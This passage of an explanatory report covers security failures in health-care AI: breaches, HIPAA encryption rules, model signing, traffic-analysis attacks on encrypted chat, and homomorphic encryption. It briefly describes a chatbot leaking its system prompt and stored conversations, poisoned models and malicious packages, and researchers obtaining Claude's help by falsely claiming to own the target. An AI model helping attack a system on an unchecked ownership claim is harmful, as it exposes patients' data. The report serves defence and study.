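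This function seems to have mattered little, because NowSecure found that it protected a user ID generated by the app. The researchers recovered more valuable data, including a username and password, from a file where the iPhone's software stores copies of replies from the internet unless the developer turns this off. An attacker would normally need physical access to the unlocked phone to read that file.

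NowSecure advised companies to remove the app and said it would withhold the encryption key until DeepSeek had fixed the problem. There seems to be no public confirmation that DeepSeek fixed it. The repair would not have been difficult. DeepSeek could have turned Apple's protection back on, moved the remaining requests to TLS and stopped storing replies that contained passwords.

### Stolen access at Xsolis

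The attackers got into Xsolis through a person. The company helps hospitals with utilization management, which means checking whether a patient's care is necessary and whether insurance should pay for it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *US healthcare AI platform Xsolis confirms data breach*, reports that the breach affected 1.4 million people, and HHS's public list of breaches gives the exact figure as 1,396,519.

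Xsolis (2026) announced in June that it had been the target of a phishing attack on 20 January and had discovered the intruder two days later. In phishing, an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts in order to get a password or make the victim open a harmful file. Xsolis doesn't say which of these happened. It isolated some computers and user accounts and, according to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), later reset every user's password. The attacker therefore probably controlled at least one account.

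Unlike Serviceaide, Xsolis confirmed that an intruder had taken data. Its announcement describes "a limited number of files", but those files concerned 1.4 million people. The letter to patients says only that someone may have accessed their information. The data included names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers, insurance details and treatment information.

None of Xsolis' notices, including its *Website Notice of Data Security Incident* (2026), mentions encryption. Most likely, the files were unencrypted or the intruder obtained them in readable form. US rules exempt properly encrypted data from breach notification if the key is safe, and a company that qualified would have a strong reason to use this exemption. However, the missing mention of encryption doesn't prove that the files were unencrypted, and a company may also notify people out of caution.

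The system decrypts a file for any account allowed to open it, so file encryption would have helped only if the intruder took the files without that permission, for example by copying them from a shared server without access to the decryption key. Requiring a physical security key at login might have stopped a phisher who had only a password. Giving each account access to fewer patients' records would have limited the damage even if an intruder got in.

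HHS lists the location of the Xsolis data as a network server, where disk encryption usually helps least. Network servers were also the most common location in large health data breaches in 2024, according to HHS's annual report to Congress.

### Closer matches from 2026

The breach at Lena Health, a small Houston company whose AI service coordinates patients' care, is a closer parallel to Serviceaide and DeepSeek than the Xsolis intrusion, in which nobody had left the data open. The HIPAA Journal's *Starr Insurance Discloses Ransomware Attack* reports that the Lena Health breach affected up to 3,651 patients, and that their data was in a public container on Amazon's storage service, S3. The data included medical record numbers and recordings of phone calls in which patients discussed their health.

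A hacker took the data in December 2025 by exploiting a flaw for which a fix was already available. FulcrumSec, the group that claimed responsibility, said in a listing quoted by DataBreaches.Net in *AI "digital helper" Lena Health breach* that Lena Health had kept the complete health information of 2,134 patients in "an unencrypted database export" in a public container. But the group told DataBreaches.Net by email that it had got in through a major vulnerability. It wouldn't have needed one to download the file if the container was fully public, and neither account makes clear whether it was.

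Lena Health's "unencrypted" export was probably encrypted on Amazon's disks, because Amazon has encrypted all new files in S3 by default since January 2023. But S3 decrypts such a file for anyone with permission to download it, which in a public container means everyone. If the attackers are right, nobody encrypted the file itself before uploading it. If someone had done so and kept the key elsewhere, the hackers could not have read the file they downloaded.

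A second case resembles both Serviceaide and DeepSeek because it combines health questions with chat logs. In *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, Madrid-García and Rujas (2026) tested a public chatbot for patients with a particular disease, which they don't name. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

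When a visitor asked a question, the web page sent the chatbot's complete configuration through the visitor's browser, including its system prompt and an access key for its database. Anyone could view this traffic with Chrome's built-in tools. One address returned the 1,000 most recent conversations without requiring a login, including each patient's question, the answer and the time. The records had no names attached, although people may identify themselves in what they write. According to its published description, the chatbot did not store chat histories.

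TLS would not have kept this information from visitors, because the visitor is at one end of the encrypted connection and can read everything that arrives. Visitors could receive other people's data even without opening the browser's tools, since typing in the question box triggered a request that returned earlier users' questions as suggestions.

Testing the model would have missed most of this. The chatbot generally refused to reveal its instructions when asked, but they were visible in the browser traffic. Madrid-García and Rujas used Claude Opus 4.6 to plan and carry out the first round of tests, after falsely telling it that they had built the chatbot. Claude didn't refuse any of their requests, including one for a program to extract the stored conversations. The researchers confirmed the findings by hand and in April 2026 told the developers, who took the chatbot offline to fix it.

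A larger exposure of the same kind involved Unimed, a Brazilian health care cooperative. TechRadar's *World's largest healthcare cooperative leaks millions of patient-doctor messages* reports that researchers at Cybernews found an open server running Kafka, software that passes messages between programs. Some messages came from patients' conversations with Unimed's AI chatbot, Sara. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had misused the data before their discovery.

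### Missing encryption and missing access control

| Case | How outsiders could get the data | Whether anyone took it | What is known about encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serviceaide | Open database | No evidence, but not ruled out | Notices don't mention it |
| DeepSeek database | Open database | Wiz viewed some; nothing known about others | Chats and keys in plain text |
| DeepSeek app | Listening on a network | No known case | Missing for some device data |
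| Xsolis | Phishing | Yes | Notices don't mention it |
| Lena Health | Unpatched flaw, public storage | Yes | Attackers say the export was unencrypted |
| Medical chatbot | Open web address | Researchers retrieved records | Conversations readable without a login |

Missing encryption fully explains only the exposure of the DeepSeek app's traffic, which held the least sensitive data. A login requirement alone would have prevented the exposures at Serviceaide, in DeepSeek's database and in the medical chatbot, while disk encryption would not have helped with any of the three. The mistake predates the current wave of AI products. In an earlier case, HHS reached a $75,000 settlement with iHealth Solutions, a medical coding and billing supplier, after a breach of patient data on an unsecured server.

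Still, the lack of field encryption probably made several of these cases much worse, because one mistake was enough to expose readable data. If a supplier has a 2% chance each year of leaving its database open and an independent 2% chance of losing control of the key, the chance of both in the same year is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. The real benefit would be smaller, because the same few people often look after both the database and the key, and someone who is careless with one may be careless with the other. It would also be smaller if the key were stored on the database server.

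Field encryption protects only the fields that a supplier can leave unsearchable. Serviceaide could probably have encrypted Social Security numbers, which identity thieves want most, with little trouble. Encrypting the clinical text would have been harder if support staff or an AI agent needed to search it. To protect such text, a supplier has to rely mainly on access control and on storing less of it.

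Suppliers can also check for open databases themselves. Wiz found DeepSeek's open database from outside the company within minutes. Serviceaide learned of its own exposed database 57 days after the exposure began. An automatic daily check that tried to open each of Serviceaide's databases over an ordinary internet connection, without a password, could have found the exposed one on the first day.

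## What US health privacy law requires of encryption

Serviceaide and Xsolis handled patient data for hospitals, so HIPAA's Security Rule applied to them. The rule governs how health care providers, insurers and their suppliers protect electronic PHI. According to HHS's *Is the use of encryption mandatory in the Security Rule?*, encryption is not mandatory but "addressable", which is stricter than optional.

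### What "addressable" means

The Security Rule has broad standards that every organisation under it must meet, and more detailed specifications for meeting them, some required and others addressable. The current text, eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, lists encryption twice, both times as addressable. For stored data, encryption falls under the access control standard, and the organisation needs a way to encrypt and decrypt PHI. For data crossing a network, it falls under the transmission security standard, and the organisation should encrypt "whenever deemed appropriate".

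HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) explains how an organisation decides whether it must encrypt. The organisation first assesses whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate in its setting, considering how much encryption would help protect the data. If it is, the organisation must encrypt. If not, the organisation must record its reasons and adopt an equivalent alternative if one is reasonable and appropriate. An organisation can therefore comply without encryption or a substitute, as long as its reasons are sound.

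Good reasons not to encrypt are now hard to find. HHS argues that most software has encryption built in and that affordable tools exist for the rest, so organisations should already be encrypting PHI in most circumstances. An organisation that decides against encryption in transit must still meet the broader standard, which requires measures against unauthorised access on the network. It's hard to think of an adequate measure for the public internet that doesn't involve encryption.

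According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, HHS first proposed requiring encryption on open networks, such as the internet and dial-up lines, but made it addressable in the final version. The final version dates from 2003, and HHS last amended the technical safeguards in 2013.

### What AI suppliers must do

The technical safeguards apply to "a covered entity or business associate". Under HIPAA, a covered entity is a provider, insurer or claims clearinghouse. The vendor of the note-drafting tool is a business associate, so it has to make and record its own decision about encryption rather than just rely on the hospital's. The same applies to a cloud company that stores the notes and an AI company that processes the vendor's prompts. HHS can take enforcement action directly against a supplier, as it did with iHealth Solutions.

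A model can also contain patient data. In HHS's view, HIPAA protects PHI in training data, prediction models and algorithm data that an organisation keeps for its health care work. If the vendor tunes its model on clinical notes and the model memorises some of them, the vendor would be wise to protect the model file as it protects the notes.

Organisations covered by HIPAA must already analyse the risks to the PHI they hold, and HHS expects that analysis to include AI tools. It should cover what kind of PHI the tool can access and how much, who receives the data, and who sees the output. A hospital that did this properly for its scheduling plugin would have to record that the plugin can open 200,000 charts, which might lead someone to question whether it needs that access.

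### When encryption removes the duty to notify

An organisation that suffers a breach of "unsecured" PHI must notify the patients and HHS. Congress defined unsecured PHI as PHI not protected by a technology that HHS has specified, and HHS then listed those technologies in guidance. Companies have a strong incentive to follow this guidance, because notifying patients is expensive and often leads to lawsuits.

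HHS refers to publications by NIST, the US standards agency. Encryption of stored data must be consistent with NIST Special Publication 800-111. Encryption of data sent over a network must comply with 800-52, which covers TLS, or with 800-77 or 800-113, which cover two kinds of virtual private network (an encrypted connection between a device and a network, or between two networks). Other methods of encrypting network data qualify if they are validated under FIPS 140-2, a federal standard for cryptographic software and hardware.

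HHS last reviewed the guidance in July 2013, and NIST has since replaced FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3. NIST wrote 800-111 for end-user devices such as laptops. HHS noted in a footnote that NIST planned guidelines for larger storage systems, and said it would consider them in a later update.

The exemption also requires that nobody has breached the key. HIPAA defines encryption as turning data into a form that someone without the key is unlikely to understand. If someone steals the vendor's encrypted backup disk, the vendor doesn't have to notify anyone unless the key was on the disk or the thief got it some other way. HHS therefore advises keeping keys on a separate device or in a separate place from the data.

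The same reasoning should exclude thefts in which the attacker gets readable data without ever seeing a key, for example through a stolen cloud credential or an open database. The company would have difficulty calling such data secured.

Even good access controls don't qualify for the exemption. *HIPAA Security Technical Safeguards*, guidance from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, explains that a breach of access controls alone requires notification, while interception of encrypted data does not. That makes sense for patients, who need to know whether a stranger could read their records. But it also gives suppliers an extra legal reason to spend money on encryption, when requiring a login would have prevented more of the exposures described in the previous section.

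### The January 2025 proposal

In January 2025, HHS proposed the first major revision of the Security Rule in more than a decade. Organisations would have to encrypt PHI, both stored and in transit, and could no longer decide for themselves whether encryption was reasonable. The limited exceptions include older equipment that can't encrypt, if its owner has a written plan to move the data elsewhere, and emergencies that make encryption infeasible. A company building a new AI product would seldom qualify for one.

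Organisations would also have to keep a written inventory of their technology and a map of how PHI moves through it. HHS would expect the inventory to include any AI software that handles PHI or was trained on it. This would help a hospital find every department that uses an AI scribe. HHS writes about AI software as a whole, so it's less clear whether the hospital would have to list the packages, adapters and training data inside the scribe. If the inventory listed only "AI scribe, version 4", nobody could have learned from it that the product contained LiteLLM.

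The proposal would also require hospitals to obtain written verification that a supplier had put the technical safeguards in place, in addition to the supplier's contractual promise to protect the data. Someone with suitable cybersecurity experience would have to analyse the supplier's systems, and the supplier would have to certify in writing that the analysis was accurate. Suppliers would need the same verification from their own subcontractors.

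This is better than a promise, but HHS asks for the analyst to be knowledgeable, not independent. The analyst would also be checking the safeguards in the rule, which don't mention prompt injection. The vendor of the scribe HiddenLayer examined already claimed that it complied with half a dozen frameworks, and one more certificate might not have exposed the route from a referral letter to the scribe's PDF service. The proposed yearly penetration test would have been more likely to find at least the flaw in the PDF service itself.

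Other parts of the proposal would require:

- multi-factor authentication, in which a user needs a second proof of identity besides a password
- automated scans for vulnerabilities at least every six months
- real-time monitoring and recording of activity in systems that handle PHI
- notice to the hospital within 24 hours when a supplier activates its emergency plan

### The cost, the objections and the delay

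HHS estimated that the proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion a year for the next four. It counted ten kinds of cost, including compliance audits, network changes, penetration tests and new contracts. It didn't count encryption, which is consistent with its view that organisations should already be encrypting. A clinic with old equipment might disagree, but on HHS's figures, requiring only encryption would have cost far less.

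The proposal drew more than 4,000 comments, according to Chambers' *HHS Best Practices for ePHI Protection*. Hospital and clinic associations asked the government to withdraw it, largely because of the cost. HHS had certified that the proposal would not have a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small organisations, although no federal funds were available specifically to help them comply.

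The companies that make electronic record systems objected more narrowly to the requirement that encryption meet "prevailing cryptographic standards", a term the proposal does not define. In *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), their trade group, the EHR Association, argues that this forces organisations to guess what compliance means and leads to uneven enforcement. The group accepts that HHS wanted wording that would survive changes in technology, but points out that the department already names NIST publications in its breach notification guidance.

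That guidance also shows what HHS was trying to avoid, since it still names a standard that NIST has replaced. HHS warns in the same proposal that quantum computers could break many of the public-key methods now in use, so today's list may not last. The association would prefer HHS to refer to the health care cybersecurity practices produced under a 2015 law, but it concedes that the main publications date from 2023 and that the programme has published nothing new since 2024. HHS could name NIST publications "and their successors", so that a small vendor would know which document to open and HHS wouldn't have to amend the rule each time NIST updated one.

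The dispute has no practical effect for now. The EHR Association reports that HHS has removed the final rule from its current regulatory agenda and delayed it until at least July 2027. This does not withdraw the proposal, so HHS could still issue a final rule or, as the association wants, start again with a new proposal.

Even if the final rule were published on 1 July 2027, under the proposed timetable it would take effect 60 days later, and organisations would then have 180 days to comply, until late February 2028. Some existing supplier contracts could stay unchanged until the end of August 2028. A hospital choosing an AI supplier today therefore has to write any stricter requirements it wants into the contract.

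### Records sent to patients' apps

In 2026, HHS did finish revising another HIPAA rule, the Privacy Rule, which controls who may use and disclose PHI and gives patients a right to copies of their own records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, confirms in *Department of Health and Human Services* that HHS published the changes on 19 November and that they take effect on 19 January 2027. Organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply, according to Gayed's *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (2026).

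Patients will be able to have their electronic records sent to a personal health app if the hospital can produce them in that form. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that the hospital must respond to a request within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible 30-day extension. Gayed adds that the hospital can't charge for access through an app or demand burdensome proof of identity when an easier check is practicable.

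Patients have good reasons to want this. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) quotes Kristen Valdes, who runs a health data company and has had to use more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease. An app that gathers the records from all those portals could help a family notice a dangerous omission.

Sending records to a personal health application also takes them outside HIPAA. Pennic explains that the new rule defines such an application as a consumer app that no covered entity or business associate manages. The hospital must protect the record on its way to the app, but once it arrives, the Security Rule doesn't require the developer to encrypt it or even password-protect the database. Other laws may still apply, including state privacy laws and the Federal Trade Commission's breach notification rule,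 which covers many health apps.

An AI scribe that a hospital buys falls under HIPAA, while a chatbot that a patient chooses normally doesn't, even if both run on the same model. Health Data Management notes that one technology company can offer both kinds of service, so a patient who sees that the company "supports HIPAA" still needs to know whether that covers the product on their phone.

### How EU law differs

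The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats encryption much as the current US rule does. Article 32 requires organisations and their suppliers to use security measures appropriate to the risk, including encryption where appropriate. They must take account of "the state of the art", which is no more precise than the wording the EHR Association objects to.

The GDPR covers more kinds of companies than HIPAA does. It protects health data whoever holds it, so a company that offers a consumer chatbot to people in the EU has security duties that it would not have under HIPAA. Encryption also exempts companies from reporting breaches less automatically than it does under HIPAA. If the thief can't read the data, the organisation need not tell the people affected, but it must still report the breach to the authorities, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone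 at risk.

### The rules applied to four kinds of failure

| Failure | Most relevant duty now | What the proposal would add | What encryption would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | Risk analysis; protecting PHI from improper alteration | AI software in the inventory | Nothing |
| Malicious package | Risk analysis | Inventory, anti-malware tools, network segmentation | Little, because the package runs where the data is readable |
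| Over-privileged plugin | Access control, unique user identification, activity records | Real-time monitoring | Nothing |
| Open database | Access control and authentication | Regular scans, penetration tests, real-time monitoring | Depends on where the encryption happens |

The law offers the least protection against a poisoned model. False medical articles on the public web aren't PHI, so the Security Rule doesn't protect a model's pretraining text. It does protect clinical notes that the vendor uses for fine-tuning, and the duty to prevent improper alteration would apply if an insider added false notes to them. The proposed inventory would help a hospital find a model already reported as poisoned, but would not detect the poisoning.

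If a package is malicious, the duty falls on the vendor, because the volunteer who maintains the package isn't a business associate. The current rule requires the vendor to limit access to authorised people and software programs. A package inside an authorised program has the same access as the program, so limiting access in this way doesn't keep the package out. The proposed network segmentation, which divides a network into separate parts, would have given more protection if the vendor had used it to separate the gateway from patient records and the open internet. A yearly penetration test would almost certainly have missed LiteLLM releases that were online for less than three hours.

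The HHS proposal would require organisations to install critical security patches within 15 days. That leaves room for the three-day waiting period that would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks.

Current law is strongest against the over-privileged plugin, which encryption does not protect against. A scheduling plugin that can open every chart is hard to reconcile with a standard that limits software to the access it has been granted for a reason. The rule also requires identifying and tracking each user, which a single shared account makes difficult, and having a way to record and examine activity. These duties are not addressable. The proposed multi-factor authentication would add little here, because it verifies a person logging in, and the plugin uses a stored credential.

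A database that strangers can access without a password is the clearest failure under the current rule, because the text in the eCFR already requires an organisation to verify that anyone seeking access is who they claim to be. Requiring encryption might not have helped, since a company could plausibly comply with disk encryption alone, which doesn't protect a running database.

The proposed scans would have been too infrequent to rely on. Serviceaide's database was open for 47 days, so a scan every six months had roughly a one in four chance of falling within that period. The proposed real-time monitoring could have raised an alarm on the first day if Serviceaide had included the database in its inventory.

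## A hospital deployment protected by encryption and signatures

A hospital can shorten its supply chain by running the model itself. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues outlined a way to do this in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. The journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, summarises the idea in *Special Report Highlights LLM Cybersecurity Threats in Radiology* (2025). The hospital installs an open model in its private cloud, behind a firewall that admits only authorised staff. Security tools monitor for unauthorised access and attempts to manipulate the model. The hospital also encrypts patient data with techniques such as homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it.

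The proposal describes a hypothetical system, so a hospital would have to fill in details such as who holds the keys. The rest of this section fills in those details by following one model download and one patient query.

### Downloading the model

The hospital's server connects to the model hub over TLS. During the handshake that opens the connection, the hub sends a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular web address. The hospital's server checks that the address is the one it asked for, that the certificate is still valid, and that the signature traces back to a certificate authority it trusts. The hub must also prove that it holds the matching private key.

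The two computers then agree on a shared secret. In a common method, elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, they start from a public point *G* on a curve. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *aG*, the other picks a secret number *b* and sends *bG*, and both can compute the shared secret *abG*. An eavesdropper sees *aG* and *bG* but can't feasibly work out *abG* with an ordinary computer. The two computers derive keys from the shared secret for a faster symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt the download.

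Developers sometimes switch off the certificate check to clear an error message. The error can appear when a hospital's firewall decrypts traffic to inspect it and then presents its own certificate. With the check off, anyone along the route can pose as the hub and send a different file. Adding the firewall's certificate to the server's trusted list is safer.

A successful TLS download shows that the file came from the hub and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the file was safe when it was uploaded. Hugging Face's customers would have received the Mir2k models with the trojan over a valid TLS connection. Encrypting the file on the hospital's disk afterwards would not have removed the trojan.

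### Model signatures and bills of materials

A signature lets the hospital check who approved the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models in 2025. A model is usually a folder of files, so a signature on the weights alone would not reveal changes to the tokenizer, the chat template or any Python code. Under the specification, the publisher's software hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The hospital recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. If someone has replaced the chat template, the check fails even though the weights are unchanged.

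Publishers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a free service that avoids permanent keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and expires within minutes. The publisher signs the model and discards the key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The key can't be stolen later because it no longer exists, and the publisher can search the log for signatures it never made. However, someone who takes over the publisher's account can still sign.

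The hospital has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept, because Mir2k could have signed its models too. Even the right publisher's signature doesn't rule out poisoned training data, which the publisher may not know about. An official pipeline can also produce a malicious release, as LiteLLM's did in October.

A publisher's signature no longer matches a model once the hospital quantizes it or merges an adapter into it. The hospital can test the modified version, sign it with its own key and have every server check that signature before loading the model. The servers then run the exact files that the hospital tested.

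Natanzi and Tang list signatures among the defences against supply chain attackers, along with sandboxes, dependency scanning, bills of materials and reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the source code and get an identical file. Comparing the files would expose a secret addition to a program, but this method is of little use for a large model. Few hospitals could afford to repeat the training, and small differences in how graphics chips order their calculations can change the weights.

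An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) lists a system's models, adapters, datasets and packages, with their versions and origins. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets. On 21 October, a hospital with such lists could have searched them for LiteLLM 1.107.0 and known within minutes which products to shut down. A bill of materials doesn't block anything, and it leaves out whatever its author didn't know about.

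Good figures on how many models have signatures or bills of materials are hard to find, but the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Ma and colleagues could trace very few of the links between datasets, so it would be impossible to write a complete AI-BOM for many models. Many people who installed LiteLLM in March did not specify a version, which is much easier than verifying a signature. Even if publishers signed every model on the hub, many users would still not check the signatures.

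### The patient query on the network

Suppose a radiologist asks the model whether a patient's kidneys are healthy enough for a scan with contrast dye. The workstation sends the question to the hospital's application, which fetches recent blood results from the patient's record and relevant passages from a search index. The application then sends the question, results and passages to the model server, which generates an answer.

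TLS has to protect each of these connections separately. Many systems end TLS at a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, and send the text onward unencrypted because their operators assume the private cloud is safe. An intruder who gets past the firewall can then read the text. The hospital can instead use mutual TLS, in which both computers present certificates, so the model server can refuse connections from everything except the approved application.

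Even with TLS on every connection, the size and timing of the traffic stay visible, as they did with the DeepSeek app. Chat services often stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. The common TLS ciphers add a constant length to each message, so longer tokens make larger packets. In November 2025, two Microsoft researchers showed that these traffic patterns can reveal the topic of a conversation.

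### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of encrypted conversations with 28 models from commercial providers. The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the topic. They had an LLM write 100 versions of a question about it and asked each version 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, trained classifiers on this data to recognise the topic, and tested them on 20 versions of the question held out from training.

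The researchers scored each attack by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are actual targets, and recall is the share of target conversations that the attack flags. A perfect attack scores 100%. The best attack scored 98% or more on 13 of the models (the paper's text gives 17) and 71.2% on the most resistant one.

Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, which made them far easier to pick out than they would be in real surveillance. The researchers therefore projected the results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. They estimated that an eavesdropper could catch 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 models, and 50% for eight of those models.

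The estimates of 100% precision are fragile, though, because a single false alarm in the test would lower them to 10.5%. The published figures are consistent with a test of about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm in 2,343 is about 4.3 in 10,000. With one target conversation for every 10,000 unrelated ones, an eavesdropper who caught half of the targets would get 4.3 false alarms for every 0.5 correct ones. That is a precision of 10.5%, the figure the paper reports for four models. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the study, also warns that the estimates are projections limited by the data.

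An eavesdropper needs access to a network that carries the traffic, and training examples for each model and topic. McDonald and Bar Or tested single questions on one topic, and expect longer conversations to reveal more. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the attack.

Providers can add random text to each packet, send several tokens together, or insert fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tried all three on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

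| Fix | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger packets |
| Five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while several other providers declined or didn't reply. Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on its Azure service. That can be true even at a score of 92.9%, because a few extra false alarms sharply reduce precision when the topic is rare. But *NetEcho* (2025) found the defences ineffective in the seven deployment settings it examined, and reports an average success rate of 95% for an attack that reconstructs both the user's prompts and the answers. The two assessments may concern different versions of the defences,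 so a hospital shouldn't assume that a provider's padding has solved the problem.

Running an open model locally doesn't remove the leak. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of ten models downloaded from Hugging Face. Their classifier was 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, against about 17% for guessing. The categories were broad, such as summarising or writing code, and the experiment used only 60 different prompts, so it provides little evidence on whether an eavesdropper could recognise a particular diagnosis.

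The firewall in the radiology design reduces the number of people who can watch the traffic. The hospital can also turn streaming off and send each answer in one piece. An observer would then see only the answer's total length and how long it took. A radiologist can probably wait a few seconds for a draft.

### Stored copies and who can decrypt them

The radiologist's question may leave several copies behind, each of which needs encryption at rest.

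| Stored copy | What it may reveal | Who or what has to decrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record | The full chart | The record system, for authorised staff |
| Prompt log | The question and the blood results sent with it | An engineer investigating a fault |
| Search index | Passages from notes | The search program, for every question |
| Backup | Everything above | The recovery system, after a failure |
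| Tuned model | Memorised notes | The model server, when it starts |

The search index is easy to overlook. It holds passages of text and their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each passage's meaning. The search program looks for passages whose embeddings are close to the question's. Natanzi and Tang warn that embeddings can leak information too, so encrypting only the passages isn't enough.

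RSNA's *An Additional Layer of Security Against Privacy-Related Risks* points out that an attacker may also alter such a database. Authenticated encryption, such as the common AES-GCM method, adds a check value to the encrypted text, and decryption fails if someone has changed the stored file. This check doesn't catch a false passage that an attacker enters through the application, because the application encrypts it and gives it a valid check value.

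Where the hospital keeps its keys matters more than which cipher it uses. In a common arrangement, envelope encryption, a data key *D* encrypts one record or one day's log, and a master key *M* encrypts *D*. The hospital stores the encrypted record beside the encrypted data key and keeps *M* in a separate key management service, which *M* never leaves. When the application needs the record, it sends the encrypted *D* to the service. The service checks that the application may have *D*, decrypts it, logs the request and returns *D*.

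Someone who steals the database or a backup therefore cannot read the records. An intruder who controls the application can still request data keys, but the service that issues them can limit the damage. If radiologists normally see 500 patients a day, it can block the application after 1,000 requests. A hospital with 200,000 patients would then lose at most 0.5% of its records in a day, provided each patient's record has its own data key. With one data key for the whole database, a single request would expose every record.

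The people who run the key service can usually give themselves permission to decrypt. To guard against insiders, Natanzi and Tang recommend separation of duties, approval procedures and audit logs. In practice, the person who manages the keys shouldn't also have access to the encrypted data, and changing the access rules should require two people. If the cloud provider runs the key service, the hospital must also either trust the provider's staff or keep the master key in its own hardware.

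Envelope encryption lets the hospital replace the master key by re-encrypting only the data keys. For ten million records with 32-byte data keys, that means re-encrypting about 320 MB of keys instead of terabytes of records. This doesn't help if a thief already has both the records and their data keys. The hospital can also make every copy of a day's prompt log unreadable, including old backups, by destroying that day's data key. Losing the master key would make all the data it protects unreadable, so the hospital needs a well-guarded spare copy. Many key services also delay deleting a key by a week or more, in case an attacker or a careless administrator ordered the deletion.

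### Computing on encrypted data

The model server normally has to decrypt the question to answer it, but homomorphic encryption removes that need. If *E* is such a method, a server that has *E*(*x*) and *E*(*y*) can produce *E*(*x* + *y*) and *E*(*xy*) without the key. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so the server can calculate an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read.

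Most systems that run language models on encrypted data use CKKS, a method that packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted object and calculates with all of them at once. Its results are approximate. Each multiplication uses up one of a limited number of levels, and when none are left, the server must run a slow refreshing operation called bootstrapping. CKKS can't compute some functions directly, so the server has to approximate them with sums and products.

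Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, used the small version of GPT-2, from 2019, and had 13 levels to use between refreshes. One refresh took 0.368 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a powerful graphics chip for AI. Producing a token took 544 seconds, and its 1,072 refreshes accounted for about 395 of them.

Other groups have run much larger models faster. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both used Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

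| Who | Encrypted task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads a 128-token prompt | 94.5 seconds on one H100, 25.3 on eight |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B writes one token | Under 100 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small reads the prompt | 4,630 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small writes one token | 544 seconds |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base processes a text | 15.0 seconds on one H100, 4.9 on eight |

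At 100 seconds per token, a 200-token answer to the radiologist would take about five and a half hours. The hospital's computer would also have to stay involved, because in most of these systems the server can't feed its own encrypted output back into the model. After each token, the hospital's computer has to decrypt the result, choose the next token and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat's server chooses the next token itself, so the hospital's computer can disconnect. This accounts for little of their longer time, since leaving the choice to the hospital's computer would save the server only about 2% of its time.

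Encryption also makes the data much larger. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that 1,024 tokens grow from about 2 MB to about 1.3 GB, which takes over ten seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second.

Homomorphic encryption is closer to practical use for tasks that don't require the model to generate text. BERT can assign a text to a category, so a hospital could use it to flag X-ray reports that mention an urgent finding. A 15-second wait might be acceptable for this task.

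Hybrid methods return part of the computation to the client. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes one for a model that processes genetic sequences. Its fastest version took 5.03 seconds for 1,024 tokens, against 1.33 seconds without encryption. But both sides ran on the same two graphics chips, so their data didn't cross an ordinary network. A slightly slower version exchanged 8.94 MB per token, or about 9 GB for the whole sequence, which would take more than a minute to send over a 1-gigabit connection.

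Homomorphic encryption also conflicts with the monitoring in the radiology design. Security tools on the model server can't check encrypted prompts for malicious instructions, so the hospital would have to check the text before encrypting it and after decrypting the answer. The encryption doesn't prove that the server ran the right model either, and a poisoned model would produce the same bad advice in encrypted form. Kanpak and Unat, like Yu and colleagues, assume that whoever runs the server follows the procedure correctly but may try to learn about the data.

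For these reasons, the encryption that Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues suggest isn't yet usable for a hospital assistant that writes answers. It would protect the hospital mainly from its cloud provider and from intruders on the model server, and a much faster technology offers some of the same protection.

### Confidential computing

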